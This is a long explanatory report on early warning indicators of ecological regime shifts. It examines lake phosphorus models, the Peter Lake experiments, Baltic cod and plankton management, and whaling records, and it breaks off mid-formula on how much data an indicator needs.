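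Farmland gives less warning partly because runoff varies so much. In the model, runoff differs from its expected level by about 36 per cent in a typical year, so the variation grows from about 0.1 gram when runoff averages 0.3 grams to about 0.36 when it averages 1.0. A pipe adds phosphorus without adding this noise. The noise makes the warning signal harder to detect, and farmland runoff is also the source of phosphorus that takes longest to reduce.

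Managers of real lakes would probably get less warning than the table shows. Contamin and Ellison chose the alarm sensitivity that gave each indicator its lowest error, which they could do because they knew when each simulated lake would shift. A manager has one lake and must set the sensitivity beforehand. The simulations also contain no measurement error, although phosphorus in water is fairly easy to measure.

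Infrequent sampling may be less of a problem here than in the model fishery, where yearly observations were too sparse. Batt's group calculated autocorrelation from simulated data sampled every two weeks, two months, one year and two years, and autocorrelation rose before the upper threshold at every interval. The lake can take decades to settle after a change, so even yearly samples can track its recovery. But when the input rose continuously, each estimate used 28 years of data, which is a long record for a manager who has to act within 35 years.

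### What happens when a manager acts on the alarm

Contamin and Ellison also simulated a manager who follows the alarm. A factory wants to discharge phosphorus into a clean lake that already receives some in farm runoff. The manager lets the discharge rise until the alarm sounds, then holds the total input at 90 per cent of its level on that date. This is possible because the two inputs add together, so cutting the factory's discharge can offset a rise in runoff.

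Few lakes shifted when the warning came very early. The risk began to rise steeply when the warning came less than about 60 years ahead, and at about 30 years a shift was nearly certain.

In the earlier runs, 30 years was enough for a pipe because the slow response eventually halved the discharge. Here the manager cuts the total by only a tenth, which brings it below the threshold of 1.0 only if the alarm sounds before the total reaches about 1.11. If the alarm sounds later, the total stays above the threshold and the lake eventually shifts.

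Contamin and Ellison varied one setting at a time and counted the lakes that shifted despite the manager's action.

| What they varied | Settings | Lakes that shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Natural variability | low, medium, high | 1.2%, 21%, 53% |
| Farm input at the start (g/m² a year) | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 10%, 23%, 36% |
| Years for total input to double | 20, 40, 60 | 35%, 19%, 18% |
| Alarm level (standard deviations above average) | 5, 10, 20 | 1.2%, 19%, 67% |
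| Input allowed after the alarm, relative to its level at the alarm | 75%, 90%, 100% | 2%, 18%, 69% |

The middle setting is the same lake in every row, so its spread from 18 to 23 per cent shows roughly how much sets of runs differ by chance.

A manager controls only the factors in the last three rows. Slowing the rise in discharge helped until the doubling time reached 40 years, but slowing it further made almost no difference. A more sensitive alarm or a deeper cut nearly eliminated the risk. The first makes the factory stop expanding sooner, and the second makes it give up more of its discharge. Contamin and Ellison did not weigh these losses against the damage from a green lake. Simply freezing the input when the alarm sounded failed in more than two-thirds of cases.

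According to the paper's abstract, managers need at least 20 years' warning to bring the probability of a shift below 5 per cent. This figure is lower than the 30 and 70 years in the body, which are for the slow response, because it assumes rapid, intensive management and accepts a small remaining risk. It cannot apply to the farmland runs, where even the fastest response needed 35 years, so it probably applies to phosphorus from a pipe that managers can close quickly. The body also gives 20 to 30 years as the minimum warning for any indicator, but Contamin and Ellison do not explain how these figures relate. For a lake surrounded by farmland, 35 to 70 years is the safer guide.

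### Lake Mendota's soils

The real Lake Mendota has gone through both kinds of intervention. Authorities finished diverting sewage from the lake in 1971. By the early 1980s this was clearly not enough, because runoff from farms and towns continued and toxic blooms were still common. Wisconsin's first programme to reduce that runoff failed because too few farmers and municipalities took part.

In work published in 1999 and reported by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Bennett calculated that phosphorus in the watershed's soils would take more than 260 years to return to its 1974 level even if over-fertilising stopped immediately. Contamin and Ellison derived their value of c from Bennett's data. Bennett also put the net addition to the soil at 14.6 grams per square metre of lake a year, nearly 50% above the highest level in their simulations. By 2007, better fertiliser planning, less phosphorus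 in cattle feed and a ban on phosphorus in urban lawn products had slowed the build-up, but the soils were still gaining phosphorus.

Carpenter modelled the long-term consequences in 2005 and found that about 60 years of pollution could take a thousand years to undo, even under the best of circumstances (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, 2005). Carpenter also found that Lake Mendota could shift to a far worse state even if phosphorus additions stopped the next day. Carpenter said of the phosphorus still in the soil, "Sooner or later it is going to hit the lakes".

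The estimate of a millennium is for a watershed left to leach at its own pace, but managers can also try to keep the phosphorus on the land. Carpenter expected the biggest gains from reducing soil erosion, with help from wetlands and wider buffers of vegetation along streams. These measures lower c in the equations, and halving c would halve runoff in the same year. Contamin and Ellison tested only cuts in what farmers add to the soil, so their figures of 35 and 70 years may be too pessimistic for a region that could control erosion quickly.

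Lake Erie shows why erosion control may help a lake less than expected. According to *Efficient protection of the Baltic Sea needs a revision of phosphorus metric*, the lake's phosphorus load fell from about 27,000 tonnes a year in the late 1960s to about 10,000 in the mid-1980s, mainly because of cuts at pipes and other point sources. The total then stayed roughly level, but after the mid-1990s the lake deteriorated again and eventually had record toxic blooms. A manager who tracked only the total would have missed that two rivers, the Maumee and the Sandusky, were carrying far more dissolved phosphorus, which algae can use readily. Researchers linked the increase to changes in farming, including no-till methods adopted to reduce erosion.

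### How long lakes take to respond to cuts

Reducing the phosphorus in soils may lower the concentration in a lake by a smaller proportion. Motew and colleagues modelled Lake Mendota's watershed in 2017, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported that halving the phosphorus in cropland soils would lower the lake's summer phosphorus concentration by 25 per cent. *Legacy phosphorus and climate change*, a 2019 conference abstract, notes that alternative practices in many farming watersheds elsewhere in the Midwest had yet to bring substantial improvements downstream.

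*Monitoring long-term trends in coregonid larval fish density* (2026) reviews cases from other lakes in which fish communities changed 10 to 15 years after phosphorus began to fall. Catches of coregonids, the family that includes whitefish, began to rise after about 10 years. When nutrient inputs had instead increased, catches of vendace, a small coregonid, took about a decade to start declining. Fish catches would therefore be a poor warning sign for a manager who has to act decades before a shift.

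A newer model of Lake Mendota separates the lake's own delay from the soil's. In the model, Hanson and colleagues stopped all phosphorus from entering the lake, which no real programme could do. The water's phosphorus dropped quickly for the first 20 years as the lake flushed itself, then slowly as the sediment released its stored phosphorus. The deep water still lost its oxygen every summer for about 95 years. Algae declined more slowly than the surface water's phosphorus for about 20 years, and water clarity and deep-water oxygen lagged behind that phosphorus for about 50 years. The organisms that phosphorus fed do not disappear when the supply stops (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2024). Hanson worries that people will mistake this delay for failure and give up on measures that are working.

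This makes it hard to judge a farm programme by its early results. After ten years, the lake could look much the same whether or not the programme was working. Measurements of the soil and of the streams that feed the lake would show the difference sooner.

*Coupled long term limnological data and sedimentary records* describes a recent decline in phosphorus in Lake Mendota's surface water and attributes part of it to "whiting", when calcite crystals form in the water and carry phosphorus to the bottom as they sink. Calcite from whiting first appears in the sediment record in the late twentieth century, and the paper interprets this as a sign that efforts to clean up the lake have moved it into a new state. Contamin and Ellison's equations do not include whiting, so the real lake may recover somewhat faster than they imply. However, whiting removes phosphorus only after it has reached the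 water, and phosphorus stored in the soil continues to leach.

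## Has an early warning ever prompted action in time in a real lake?

In June 2015, researchers who were fertilising Peter Lake in Michigan stopped when warning indicators passed preset limits, and the lake's algae soon declined to normal levels. This is the best evidence that a warning can prompt action in time in a real lake, although the researchers controlled the fertiliser themselves and could stop adding it within a day. An earlier experiment in the same lake had shown that warning signals appear well before a shift is complete, but nobody tried to stop that shift.

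### Adding bass to Peter Lake

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* describes an experiment on Peter Lake, which covers 2.7 hectares, and the smaller Paul Lake. The two were one lake until an earthen dike divided them. In 2008, small fish dominated Peter Lake and largemouth bass dominated Paul Lake. Over three summers, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues gradually shifted Peter Lake from dominance by small fish to dominance by predators, the reverse of the change in the model fishery. They left Paul Lake alone as a reference.

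Peter Lake started with 39 adult bass. The team added 12 in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and another 15 in July 2009. The adults bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young bass. The small fish hid, then declined in number, and larger water fleas, which graze on algae, became more common. By mid-August 2010, Peter Lake resembled Paul Lake in its numbers of small fish, its animal plankton and its algae.

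Counting fish is slow, so the team looked for signals in chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, which floating sensors measured every five minutes. The team calculated most of the indicators from the previous 28 days of daily values.

| Indicator in Peter Lake | When it pointed to a shift |
|---|---|
| Variance high | most of 2009 and early 2010 |
| Recovery rate near zero | 4–29 July 2009, and until 25 July 2010 |
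| Autocorrelation near 1 | about 29 June to 3 August 2009, and until late July 2010 |
| Slow swings strong relative to rapid ones | late 2008, much of 2009 and the first half of 2010 |

Paul Lake had the same weather but showed no comparable signals, so weather is unlikely to explain them. The recovery rate first fell close to zero about 13 months before the food web finished changing. That lead time is measured to the end of the shift, and the last date when intervention would have worked may have been much earlier. Most of the young bass had probably hatched by July 2009, so removing the added adults then might not have stopped the change. Carpenter and Cole's group say they did not design the experiment to test this.

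They also describe the conditions as ideal for detecting a warning, because the driver rose slowly compared with the plankton's response, the sensors sampled often, and a reference lake was nearby. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists find early warning indicators of major ecological change* reports that Batt spent two and a half years on the sensor data. A manager could not have waited nearly that long. Some variables gave a first alarm more than a year before the major shift, but measures of larger processes, such as the ecosystem's net production, were terrible indicators.

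### Quickest detection

To respond within a single summer, the team needed a rule that would turn a rising indicator into an alarm on the same day. They chose quickest detection, which Carpenter (2016), in *Early Warnings of Big Changes in Ecosystems*, traces to Cold War efforts to spot incoming missiles. Boettiger (2012) gives the formula:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁)·Λₙ, with Λₙ = g(xₙ)/f(xₙ)

Here xₙ is the indicator's value on day n, f(xₙ) is how probable that value would be if nothing had changed, and g(xₙ) is how probable it would be after a change. When Λ is above 1, that day's value favours a change. The alarm sounds when the running total R passes a chosen limit A. Multiplied out, the formula becomes

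Rₙ = Λₙ + ΛₙΛₙ₋₁ + ΛₙΛₙ₋₁Λₙ₋₂ + …

with one term for each day on which the change might have begun. The method therefore does not need to know the starting date.

*Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms* (Carpenter, Batt and colleagues, 2015) reports that the criterion in the team's 2014 experiment was a rise of more than two standard deviations above the reference lake. Suppose x is the indicator's height above the reference lake in standard deviations, and f and g are bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 and 2. Then Λ = exp(2x − 2). While x stays at 0, R settles at about 0.16. The table shows what happens if x then jumps to a new level and stays there, using an invented limit of A = 1,000.

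| New level of x | Λ each day | Days until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 54.6 | 2 |

Confirmation therefore takes only days once the indicator is clearly high. The limit, A, also controls how often false alarms occur. If nothing has changed, Λ averages exactly 1, because rare high values balance the many low ones, and R grows by an average of 1 a day. The average wait for a false alarm is at least A days, so a limit of 1,000 would give an average of at most about one false alarm in eight summers of monitoring.

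That guarantee assumes that the daily values are independent. With 28-day windows, consecutive values share 27 days of data, so one unusual day affects 28 values in a row and false alarms become more frequent. The researchers also did not base A on an acceptable rate of false alarms. According to Boettiger, they tried a range of limits and chose one where small changes did not affect the result.

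Boettiger doubted that quickest detection suited early warnings at all. The method looks for a sudden jump between two fixed distributions, but theory predicts that variance rises gradually as a threshold approaches. Boettiger also objected to using Paul Lake as the reference in the bass experiment, because it was already in the state that Peter Lake was heading for, so its variance was a poor guide to what is normal before a shift. This second objection does not apply to the later fertilisation experiments, in which Paul Lake was the healthy, unfertilised lake. The first objection still applies, although a gradual rise can eventually look enough like a jump to trigger the alarm. Because of this mismatch, the formula cannot give the false-alarm rate, which has to be estimated from real lakes.

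### The 2015 halt

The next experiment was designed to test whether it is already too late to prevent a lake's collapse by the time an indicator responds. The team switched from fish to algal blooms, which are easier to produce and measure. The award text on Grantome, a research grant database, shows that they had planned well in advance to fertilise several lakes and then stop fertilising one of them in response to warning signals.

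On 1 June 2015, researchers began adding 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre to Peter Lake every day, along with nitrogen. *Long-term studies and reproducibility* (Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson, 2019) gives the lake's natural supply as about 0.3 milligrams a day. Paul Lake received no added nutrients. A third lake received nutrients continuously, to show what would happen if the additions were not halted.

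Each day the team downloaded the sensor data, and a computer recalculated the variance and autocorrelation and ran the quickest-detection test. If the test raised an alarm, the computer texted and emailed every team member, since they were spread across the continent. The stopping rule required alarms in more than one measurement, including phycocyanin, a pigment found in cyanobacteria. This made it less likely that a single faulty sensor or odd variable would end the experiment early.

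Around 19 to 24 June, the autocorrelation of Peter Lake's chlorophyll rose sharply relative to Paul Lake's. Batt and colleagues found the same rise in five-minute readings and in hourly, daily and two-day averages. The additions ended on 29 June, after four weeks. By then the lake had received 87 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre, about a third of the total for the whole summer of 2014.

The algae in Peter Lake declined quickly and conditions became similar to those in Paul Lake, while a large bloom formed in the lake that was still receiving nutrients. Michael Pace, who led the experiment, said the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom (Samarrai (2017), in *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*). He presumably meant the bloom in the continuously enriched lake.

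Two weeks was enough because the preset rule cut the time needed to decide to nearly zero, and implementing the decision only required withholding the next dose. A lake board that meets once a month could have missed the whole window. Each week of delay would also have added another 21 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre.

Some visible change came before the alarm, however. From early in the summer until the halt, chlorophyll in Peter Lake averaged 15.6 milligrams per cubic metre, compared with 1.7 to 9.7 in most years without added nutrients. The title of the team's paper, *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings*, suggests that they saw the halt as reversing a bloom that had already begun. The automated chlorophyll record that Batt's group analysed is harder to interpret. It shows a major peak between about 9 and 19 June but low values by the time of the halt.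 A 28-day window ending in late June would have included that peak, so the rise in autocorrelation may partly reflect algae that had already declined.

It is also uncertain whether Peter Lake would have had a large bloom without the halt. In 2014, at the same daily dose, it bloomed after 70 days, but in 2013 it did not bloom even though the team increased the dose all summer. Pace and colleagues found that the lake's water was the brownest on record in those two years, and that brown water strongly suppresses algae, probably by blocking light or tying up nutrients. In 2015 the algae responded to the phosphorus about as much as in earlier years, so a bloom would have been likely. Still, the test covered only one lake in one summer, and used a different lake to estimate what would have happened without the halt.

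### How often the alarms were right

Early warnings have sometimes failed. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* covers six summers of fertilisation, counting each lake's summers separately, and reports blooms in five of them. At least one indicator gave a warning before the chlorophyll peak in all but one case, and larger blooms produced more signals. The warnings came between 1 and 61 days ahead, which was too variable to plan around.

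Even the count of five depends on how a bloom is defined. The six cases seem to be Peter Lake and nearby Tuesday Lake in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Pace and colleagues report no bloom in Peter Lake in 2013, and Carpenter and Batt's group report no cyanobacterial bloom in Tuesday Lake in 2014. That leaves at most four cyanobacterial blooms, so the count of five probably includes any large peak in chlorophyll.

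The lead time reported for a single bloom can vary considerably, as it did for the 2014 experiment. Carpenter and Batt's group report a significant rise in the variability and autocorrelation of the pigments in Peter Lake more than 55 days before the bloom. In the 2016 talk, Carpenter counted from the alarms in late June and gave a lead time of 20 to 40 days. A manager who needed six weeks to cut nutrients would have enough time only if the first figure applied.

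The longer figure may also overstate what the indicators detected. The bloom began after 70 days of fertilisation, so a signal 55 days earlier came within about two weeks of the first dose. In Tuesday Lake, autocorrelation also rose about 14 days after fertilisation began, but the cyanobacteria never bloomed. Both rises could reflect the arrival of nutrients rather than an approaching bloom. An agency that relied on autocorrelation alone would have intervened in Tuesday Lake unnecessarily. The team read autocorrelation together with standard deviation, which did not rise significantly until day 80, and so counted the lake as a correct forecast of no bloom.

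In the later paper *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics*, Buelo, Pace and colleagues (2022) compared how often true and false alarms occurred. They fertilised a lake again and combined the results with data from past summers, including some when nobody added nutrients. Alarms based on the standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when a lake was approaching a bloom as when it was not. Alarms based on autocorrelation were much rarer, and true alarms were no more frequent than false ones for any variable.

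How much a manager should trust an alarm depends on how common blooms are. If one lake in five is heading for a bloom, and we treat the ratios as describing a single alarm, an alarm with a ratio of 2.5 raises the probability of a bloom from 20 to 38 per cent, and one with a ratio of 8.3 raises it to 67 per cent. A third of the alarms from even the best variable would be false. This may be acceptable for a cheap response, such as testing the water for toxins, but a town would probably want better odds before closing a treatment plant's outflow.

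The result for autocorrelation complicates the 2015 success, because Batt and colleagues describe the halt as a response to increased autocorrelation. The indicator rose at the right time that summer but has not proved reliable across the full set of experiments. Requiring an alarm in the standard deviation as well looks safer, although the warning would sometimes come later.

Measuring many places in a lake at once might in principle replace weeks of waiting for a time series. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) fertilised a lake to cause an algal bloom and found that, before the bloom, variation across the lake's surface changed as theory predicts. They found no such change in an unfertilised lake. Buelo's group got little or no warning from similar spatial measures, so managers cannot yet rely on them.

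### How far the halt carries over to managed lakes

Ending the fertiliser additions to Peter Lake cut its phosphorus supply by about 91 per cent overnight, from 3.3 to 0.3 milligrams per square metre a day. The added phosphorus did not carry over to the next year either. Pace and colleagues found an average of 13.7 milligrams of phosphorus per cubic metre in springs that followed a fertilised summer and 13.3 in other springs. At a lake like Mendota, where the surrounding soils store phosphorus, the same alarm and stopping rule would have achieved almost nothing for decades.

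Most managers also lack a reference lake like Paul Lake. In 2015, autocorrelation in Paul Lake peaked around 19 June, just as Peter Lake's began to climb. Without the reference lake, the team could not have told a response to the nutrients from something that affected both lakes that week. A manager could compare the lake with its own past instead, but only if the record is long and the weather has not changed much.

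Agreeing on a stopping rule was easy because nobody lost anything when the team obeyed it. Farmers, factories and towns would lose from a real halt, so they would have reason to dispute the limits beforehand and the alarm afterwards. A preset rule can still save time by moving that dispute ahead of the emergency. A credible rule would have to name the measurements, the limits and the size of the cut, and the people bound by it would have to accept some false alarms.

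The monitoring was also expensive. Carpenter estimated that the experiment took eight people several years and probably cost a million dollars. Researchers do not appear to have repeated the halt in another lake since. The 2026 review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* still uses the addition of bass to Peter Lake as its example of a controlled whole-lake experiment.

Pace concluded from the 2015 result only that early warnings can help to manage blooms "if rapid reductions of nutrient inputs or treatments for algae are possible". Pace thought it would be better to prevent blooms by reducing nutrients from the start.

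## Did real fisheries get enough warning?

In the Baltic Sea, most warnings came too late to be useful. Signals in plankton records appeared zero to four years before an abrupt change in the late 1980s. Western Baltic cod later spent about a decade at dangerously low numbers before ministers closed the fishery. Whaling records seem to contain signals from up to 40 years before whale stocks collapsed, but some of those records are false.

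### Plankton in the Central Baltic

Between 1988 and 1993 the Central Baltic went through a regime shift that affected several levels of the food web. Inflows from the North Sea had dwindled since the early 1980s, leaving the Baltic with less salt and oxygen. The water was also warming, and overfishing and nutrient pollution probably contributed.

Lindegren, Dakos and colleagues (2012), in *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts*, tested whether monitoring data could have given a warning. They dated the shift to 1988 and used spring records, starting in 1960, for two copepods. These are tiny crustaceans that young cod, herring and sprat eat. *Pseudocalanus* declined as the water became less salty, and *Acartia* increased as the water warmed. For the standard indicators, they counted a signal when a value fell outside the 95 per cent range of its own past values.

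They also tried the shiftogram, a method designed to find breaks in a record. It fits a statistical model with a break at a given year, scores the fit, and repeats this for other years. The score is lowest where a break explains the data best, so a falling score may mean a shift is coming. A companion test, the alertogram, checks whether the fall is too steep to be due to chance.

| Method | Lead (years) | What the records showed |
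|---|---|---|
| Variance over time | 1–2 | *Pseudocalanus* rose but stayed within its past range; *Acartia* left its range only after the shift |
| Autocorrelation | 0–1 | fell, although theory predicts a rise |
| Variance between sampling stations | 0–1 | *Pseudocalanus* signalled a year ahead, *Acartia* only after the shift |
| Correlation between stations | 1 | both species signalled, but natural patchiness could explain it |
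| Trend analysis | 1 | signal only if the data include 1987 |
| Shiftogram | 2–4 | *Pseudocalanus* signalled 3–4 years ahead, *Acartia* 2 |
| Alertogram | 1 | *Pseudocalanus* signalled in 1985–87, *Acartia* in 1990 |

A manager at the time would have had little reason to act on most of these signals. The rise in variance looked ordinary by past standards, and the fall in autocorrelation would have suggested the system was becoming more stable. The trend analysis needed the spring samples from 1987, so it could have raised an alarm only months before the shift.

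The shiftogram did better, giving the same result when Lindegren's group removed all the data from after the shift. However, the shortened record still ran up to the shift, and the data from 1986 and 1987 may have helped to reveal a change that began in 1984. To find out when the method would have given a warning, someone would have to run it on data ending in 1984, then 1985, and so on. The choice of species also benefited from hindsight, because researchers already knew both copepods had changed drastically.

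Even a genuine four-year warning would have been of limited use, because managers could not restore the North Sea inflows or cool the water. They could have cut fishing, which might have softened the shift.

### The decline of Western Baltic cod

Fishing was much more clearly to blame further west. Until the stock declined, about 1,100 small German boats set nets for cod within sight of the coast. Möllmann, Cormon and colleagues (2021) report in *Tipping point realized in cod fishery* that catches had fallen to less than a tenth of their late-1990s level and the number of boats had halved. For most of the period since 1970, the fishing mortality rate was above 1, high enough for fishing alone to kill more than 63 per cent of the fish in a year.

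The adult stock was large until 1985, small from 1986 to 1993, large again until 2007 and small afterwards. The number of young fish per tonne of adults always changed before the adult stock did, so it might serve as an early sign. But Möllmann's group found these changes with a method that required each period to last at least ten years, so it could not have confirmed a new period without ten years of data.

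Managers also believed the stock was healthier than it was. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on catches, estimates the size of the stock each year from catch records and surveys. After 2014, updated data lowered the estimate of spawning fish from a comfortable level to around Bₗᵢₘ, the level below which reproduction suffers. Since 2013, some forecasts made two years ahead had been more than 60 per cent too high. If a forecast is 60 per cent too high, a quota meant to take 20 per cent of the stock would take 32 per cent.

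Ministers made matters worse by consistently setting quotas above the scientific advice. Boats generally landed far less than their quotas allowed, so the quotas barely limited the catch.

The European Commission judges the managers less harshly in its *Proposal for a Council Regulation fixing the fishing opportunities* (2026), saying that Baltic quotas up to 2019 fitted the target ranges for nearly all stocks with this kind of advice, based on the estimates available at the time. This is a weak defence because a quota that fits an overestimate of a stock is too high for the actual stock. The Commission also dates the discovery that western cod had been below Bₗᵢₘ for many years to 2021, but the estimates had started to fall well before then.

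According to the Commission's latest account, the stock has been below Bₗᵢₘ for most of the past 15 years, a period that began in about 2011. Ministers decided in 2021 to close the targeted fishery, and the closure took effect in 2022, according to CCB's *NGOs to EU decision makers* (2025), a statement by environmental groups. Confirmation therefore took up to ten years, while deciding on the closure and implementing it took about one.

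### Why cuts brought no recovery

Fishing mortality had already dropped to record lows in 2016–2018, but the adult stock did not grow. Möllmann and colleagues argue that the cuts were smaller than they looked. So few young fish were joining the stock that fishing mortality divided by the number of young averaged a record high. This measure explains the stock's history better than fishing mortality alone, but partly because a small stock produces few young, which raises the measure.

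To include the effect of warming, they fitted a model whose resting points satisfy

α + βz − z³ = 0

Here z represents the adult stock, α depends on fishing per young fish, and β depends on sea temperature. When 27α² is less than 4β³, the equation has three solutions. The outer two are stable, so the stock can settle at either a high or a low level. If β = 3, this happens when α is between −2 and 2. In the fitted model, the stock was in this two-state zone when it collapsed in the 1980s and recovered in the 1990s. After collapsing again in the late 1990s, it moved steadily away from the zone, towards a stable depleted state.

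Möllmann's group call the depleted state "likely irreversible", but in their model warming makes the stock respond more smoothly to fishing, so a deep enough cut in fishing relative to the number of young fish should still rebuild the stock gradually. However, warm water seems to keep that number low. They too conclude that recovery would need low fishing pressure for a long time.

Cuts in fishing have worked elsewhere. *Regime shift dynamics, tipping points and the success of fisheries management* finds that North Sea plaice and hake grew to record numbers after fishing fell, although some of the extra hake came from other waters. North Sea cod did not recover, but cod fishing was still above its target level.

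Statistics might at least show managers whether a cut in fishing is working. In *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems*, Clements, McCarthy and Blanchard (2019) looked for signals that precede a recovery. In simulations with the slowest reduction in fishing, a measure combining autocorrelation and body size gave a signal in over 86 per cent of recovering cod stocks and 13 per cent of the others. In real surveys, they found no such signal for Western Baltic cod, and that stock did not recover. For North Sea cod, 3 of the 15 measures they tried gave a signal from 2011 onwards. That stock had still not recovered ten years later, so the signal was either premature or false.

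### From survey to quota

Baltic quotas are set about a year after the last full year of catch data ends. The table shows the timeline for the 2027 quotas, with dates from the European Commission and EUbusiness' *EU Commission sets out fish quota proposals for 2027 in Baltic Sea* (2026).

| Step | Date | Months since the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Last full year of catch data ends | 31 December 2025 | 0 |
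| ICES publishes its assessment and advice | 29 May 2026 | 5 |
| Baltic governments discuss the advice | June 2026 | 5–6 |
| Commission proposes quotas | 24 August 2026 | 8 |
| Ministers agree on quotas | 26 October 2026 | 10 |
| Formal adoption due | November 2026 | 10–11 |
| Quotas take effect | 1 January 2027 | 12 |
| Quotas expire | 31 December 2027 | 24 |

The ordinary cycle would first change a stock's quota 24 months after it began to fail if the failure started in January 2025, or about 12 months after if it started in December 2025. Boats at the end of 2027 will fish under limits based on catches from two years earlier, which is why errors in two-year forecasts do so much damage.

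A one-year warning, like most of those in the plankton records, could therefore expire before the next quota began. A warning of two to four years would allow one or two new quotas if ministers acted on the first alarm instead of waiting another year for confirmation.

The advice for western cod covers an even longer period. In May 2025, ICES recommended catching none in 2026 or 2027. That was 31 months before the end of the period. It had allowed 24 tonnes the year before, according to FishSec's *Overview -ICES advice on Baltic Sea fishing opportunities* (2025). In May 2026, ICES repeated its advice for 2027.

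Ministers have never followed this advice fully, because nets set for other fish also catch cod, and a limit of zero would close those fisheries. The Commission proposed a limit of 31 tonnes for this by-catch in 2027, equal to the landings boats reported in 2025. This would have been an 88 per cent cut, which implies a 2026 limit of about 260 tonnes.

Ministers kept the 2026 limit, as EUbusiness' *EU Council reaches agreement on 2027 fishing quotas for Baltic Sea* (2026) reports. They also kept the ban on recreational cod fishing. Poland had opposed the cut, according to the Polish news report *UE* (Nasz Dziennik, 2026). The 2026 limit was unchanged from 2025, EUbusiness notes, so boats have been allowed about eight times what they reported landing that year.

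The ministers knew that both Baltic cod stocks were below Bₗᵢₘ. All eight EU countries on the Baltic acknowledged this in November 2025, in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Regulation fixing the fishing opportunities* (2025). The limit is generous enough that by-catch could rise several times over, although it does not force anyone to catch more cod and the targeted fishery remains closed. ICES has been unable to estimate the true by-catch, so boats may already take more than the 31 tonnes.

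### What delay costs

Shertzer and Prager (2007), in *Delay in fishery management*, simulated late cuts in fishing and found that delay reduced catches, slowed rebuilding and raised the risk of collapse. They attribute such delays to politics, since cuts are unpopular and cause immediate losses. Managers may also focus on the uncertainty of the advice, or hope that many young fish will join the stock and make cuts unnecessary. According to Mangin (2017), the simulations show that the longer managers delay, the larger the cuts must be and the longer they must last.

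Suppose managers want to rebuild a fish stock from 60 units to 100 within ten years. The stock would grow by 15 per cent a year without fishing, but boats now take about 22 per cent of the fish each year, so it shrinks by 10 per cent a year.

| Years of delay | Stock when cuts begin | Share boats can then take each year | Total catch over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 8.5% | 74 |
| 1 | 54 | 6.9% | 66 |
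| 2 | 49 | 4.8% | 59 |
| 3 | 44 | 2.1% | 52 |
| 4 | 39 | target out of reach | – |

Boats catch more at first if managers wait, but less over the ten years. If managers wait four years, even a complete ban would rebuild the stock only to 91 by the deadline, so the last date when a ban could work in time falls between the third and fourth years. Real stocks vary more, and a run of poor years would make that date earlier.

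Hoping for a good year is sometimes reasonable. According to the European Commission, Baltic sprat declined after record low numbers of young in 2021–2023, then almost doubled after very good years in 2024 and 2025. Ministers raised the sprat quota for 2027 by 44 per cent. Western cod, however, have produced few young since 2016, so a manager who started waiting for a good year then would not yet have seen one.

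### The whaling records

The longest warning comes from whales. Commercial whalers recorded the lengths of the whales they killed, and the average fell by up to 4 metres over 70 years. Christopher Clements and four co-workers combined these lengths with changes in abundance for blue, fin, sei and sperm whales, and found warning signals up to 40 years before stocks collapsed worldwide. When the University of Zurich announced the result in 2017, Clements suggested that the technique "could allow interventions to be put in place" for other species. Forty years would be ample time to intervene, because whaling can stop as soon as the ships stay in port.

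Clapham and Ivashchenko (2018), in *Whaling catch data are not reliable for analyzing body size shifts*, report that Soviet and Japanese whalers falsified the lengths of sperm whales to hide catches below the legal minimum, which was 11.6 metres for the Soviet fleet. Even accurate records could mislead, because large male sperm whales live near the ice. When fleets moved north into waters with more females and young, the average length would have fallen whether or not the stock was in trouble.

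The blue whale data have a similar problem. In the early 1960s, whalers switched to a smaller subspecies, the pygmy blue whale, which lowered the average length of the catch. Among Antarctic blue whales, the reported drop in length came only after the population had fallen to 1 per cent of its former size, far too late to serve as a warning.

The criticism is less damaging to the data on the other two species. Japanese lengths for southern fin whales are probably mostly reliable, but nobody had checked the sei whale data. The Soviet Union also exaggerated its catches of both species, so some of the North Pacific lengths are made up. Clements, Blanchard and Nash (2018), in *Reply to ‘Whaling catch data are not reliable’*, thanked the critics for pointing out the problems.

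Clapham and Ivashchenko accept that overhunting probably reduced average lengths and that reliable records might reveal a decline in numbers. Managers at the time could hardly have used this signal for sperm whales, because whalers were falsifying the lengths they reported. They might have noticed fin whales' average length falling without modern statistics, but they could not have known how large a fall meant danger. The 2017 analysis does not show this either, because it examined stocks already known to have collapsed. Managers would also need to know how often lengths fall in stocks that survive.

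Baltic managers now face a similar question about plaice. The stock is at a historic high, but the condition of individual fish has worsened substantially over six years. ICES advised that catches could rise by 2 per cent in 2027, but the European Commission proposed no increase because the fish were in poor condition. Ministers raised the limit by 3 per cent.

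## Why do warnings come late, and what can managers do instead of waiting?

Warnings come late mainly because an indicator is an average over past data, and an ecosystem that recovers slowly takes decades to produce enough data for a reliable average. Machine-learning detectors do better on simulated records but have so far done poorly on lakes. Managers who cannot cut a driver quickly are usually safer keeping it well below the suspected threshold. This has a yearly cost, and economic models show that it is not always worthwhile.

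### How much data an indicator needs

If the true variance rises steadily, an estimate from a rolling window matches the true value at the middle of the window, so a 20-year window runs ten years behind. A 10-year window runs only five years behind but contains half the data. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) write in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that the window has to be long enough to capture how the system behaves, but short enough to leave a long series of indicator values for detecting a trend.

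Sampling more often helps only up to a point. In the simple model of random shocks with recovery rate k, the relative error of an estimate of k from a record of length T is at best about

√(2/(kT))

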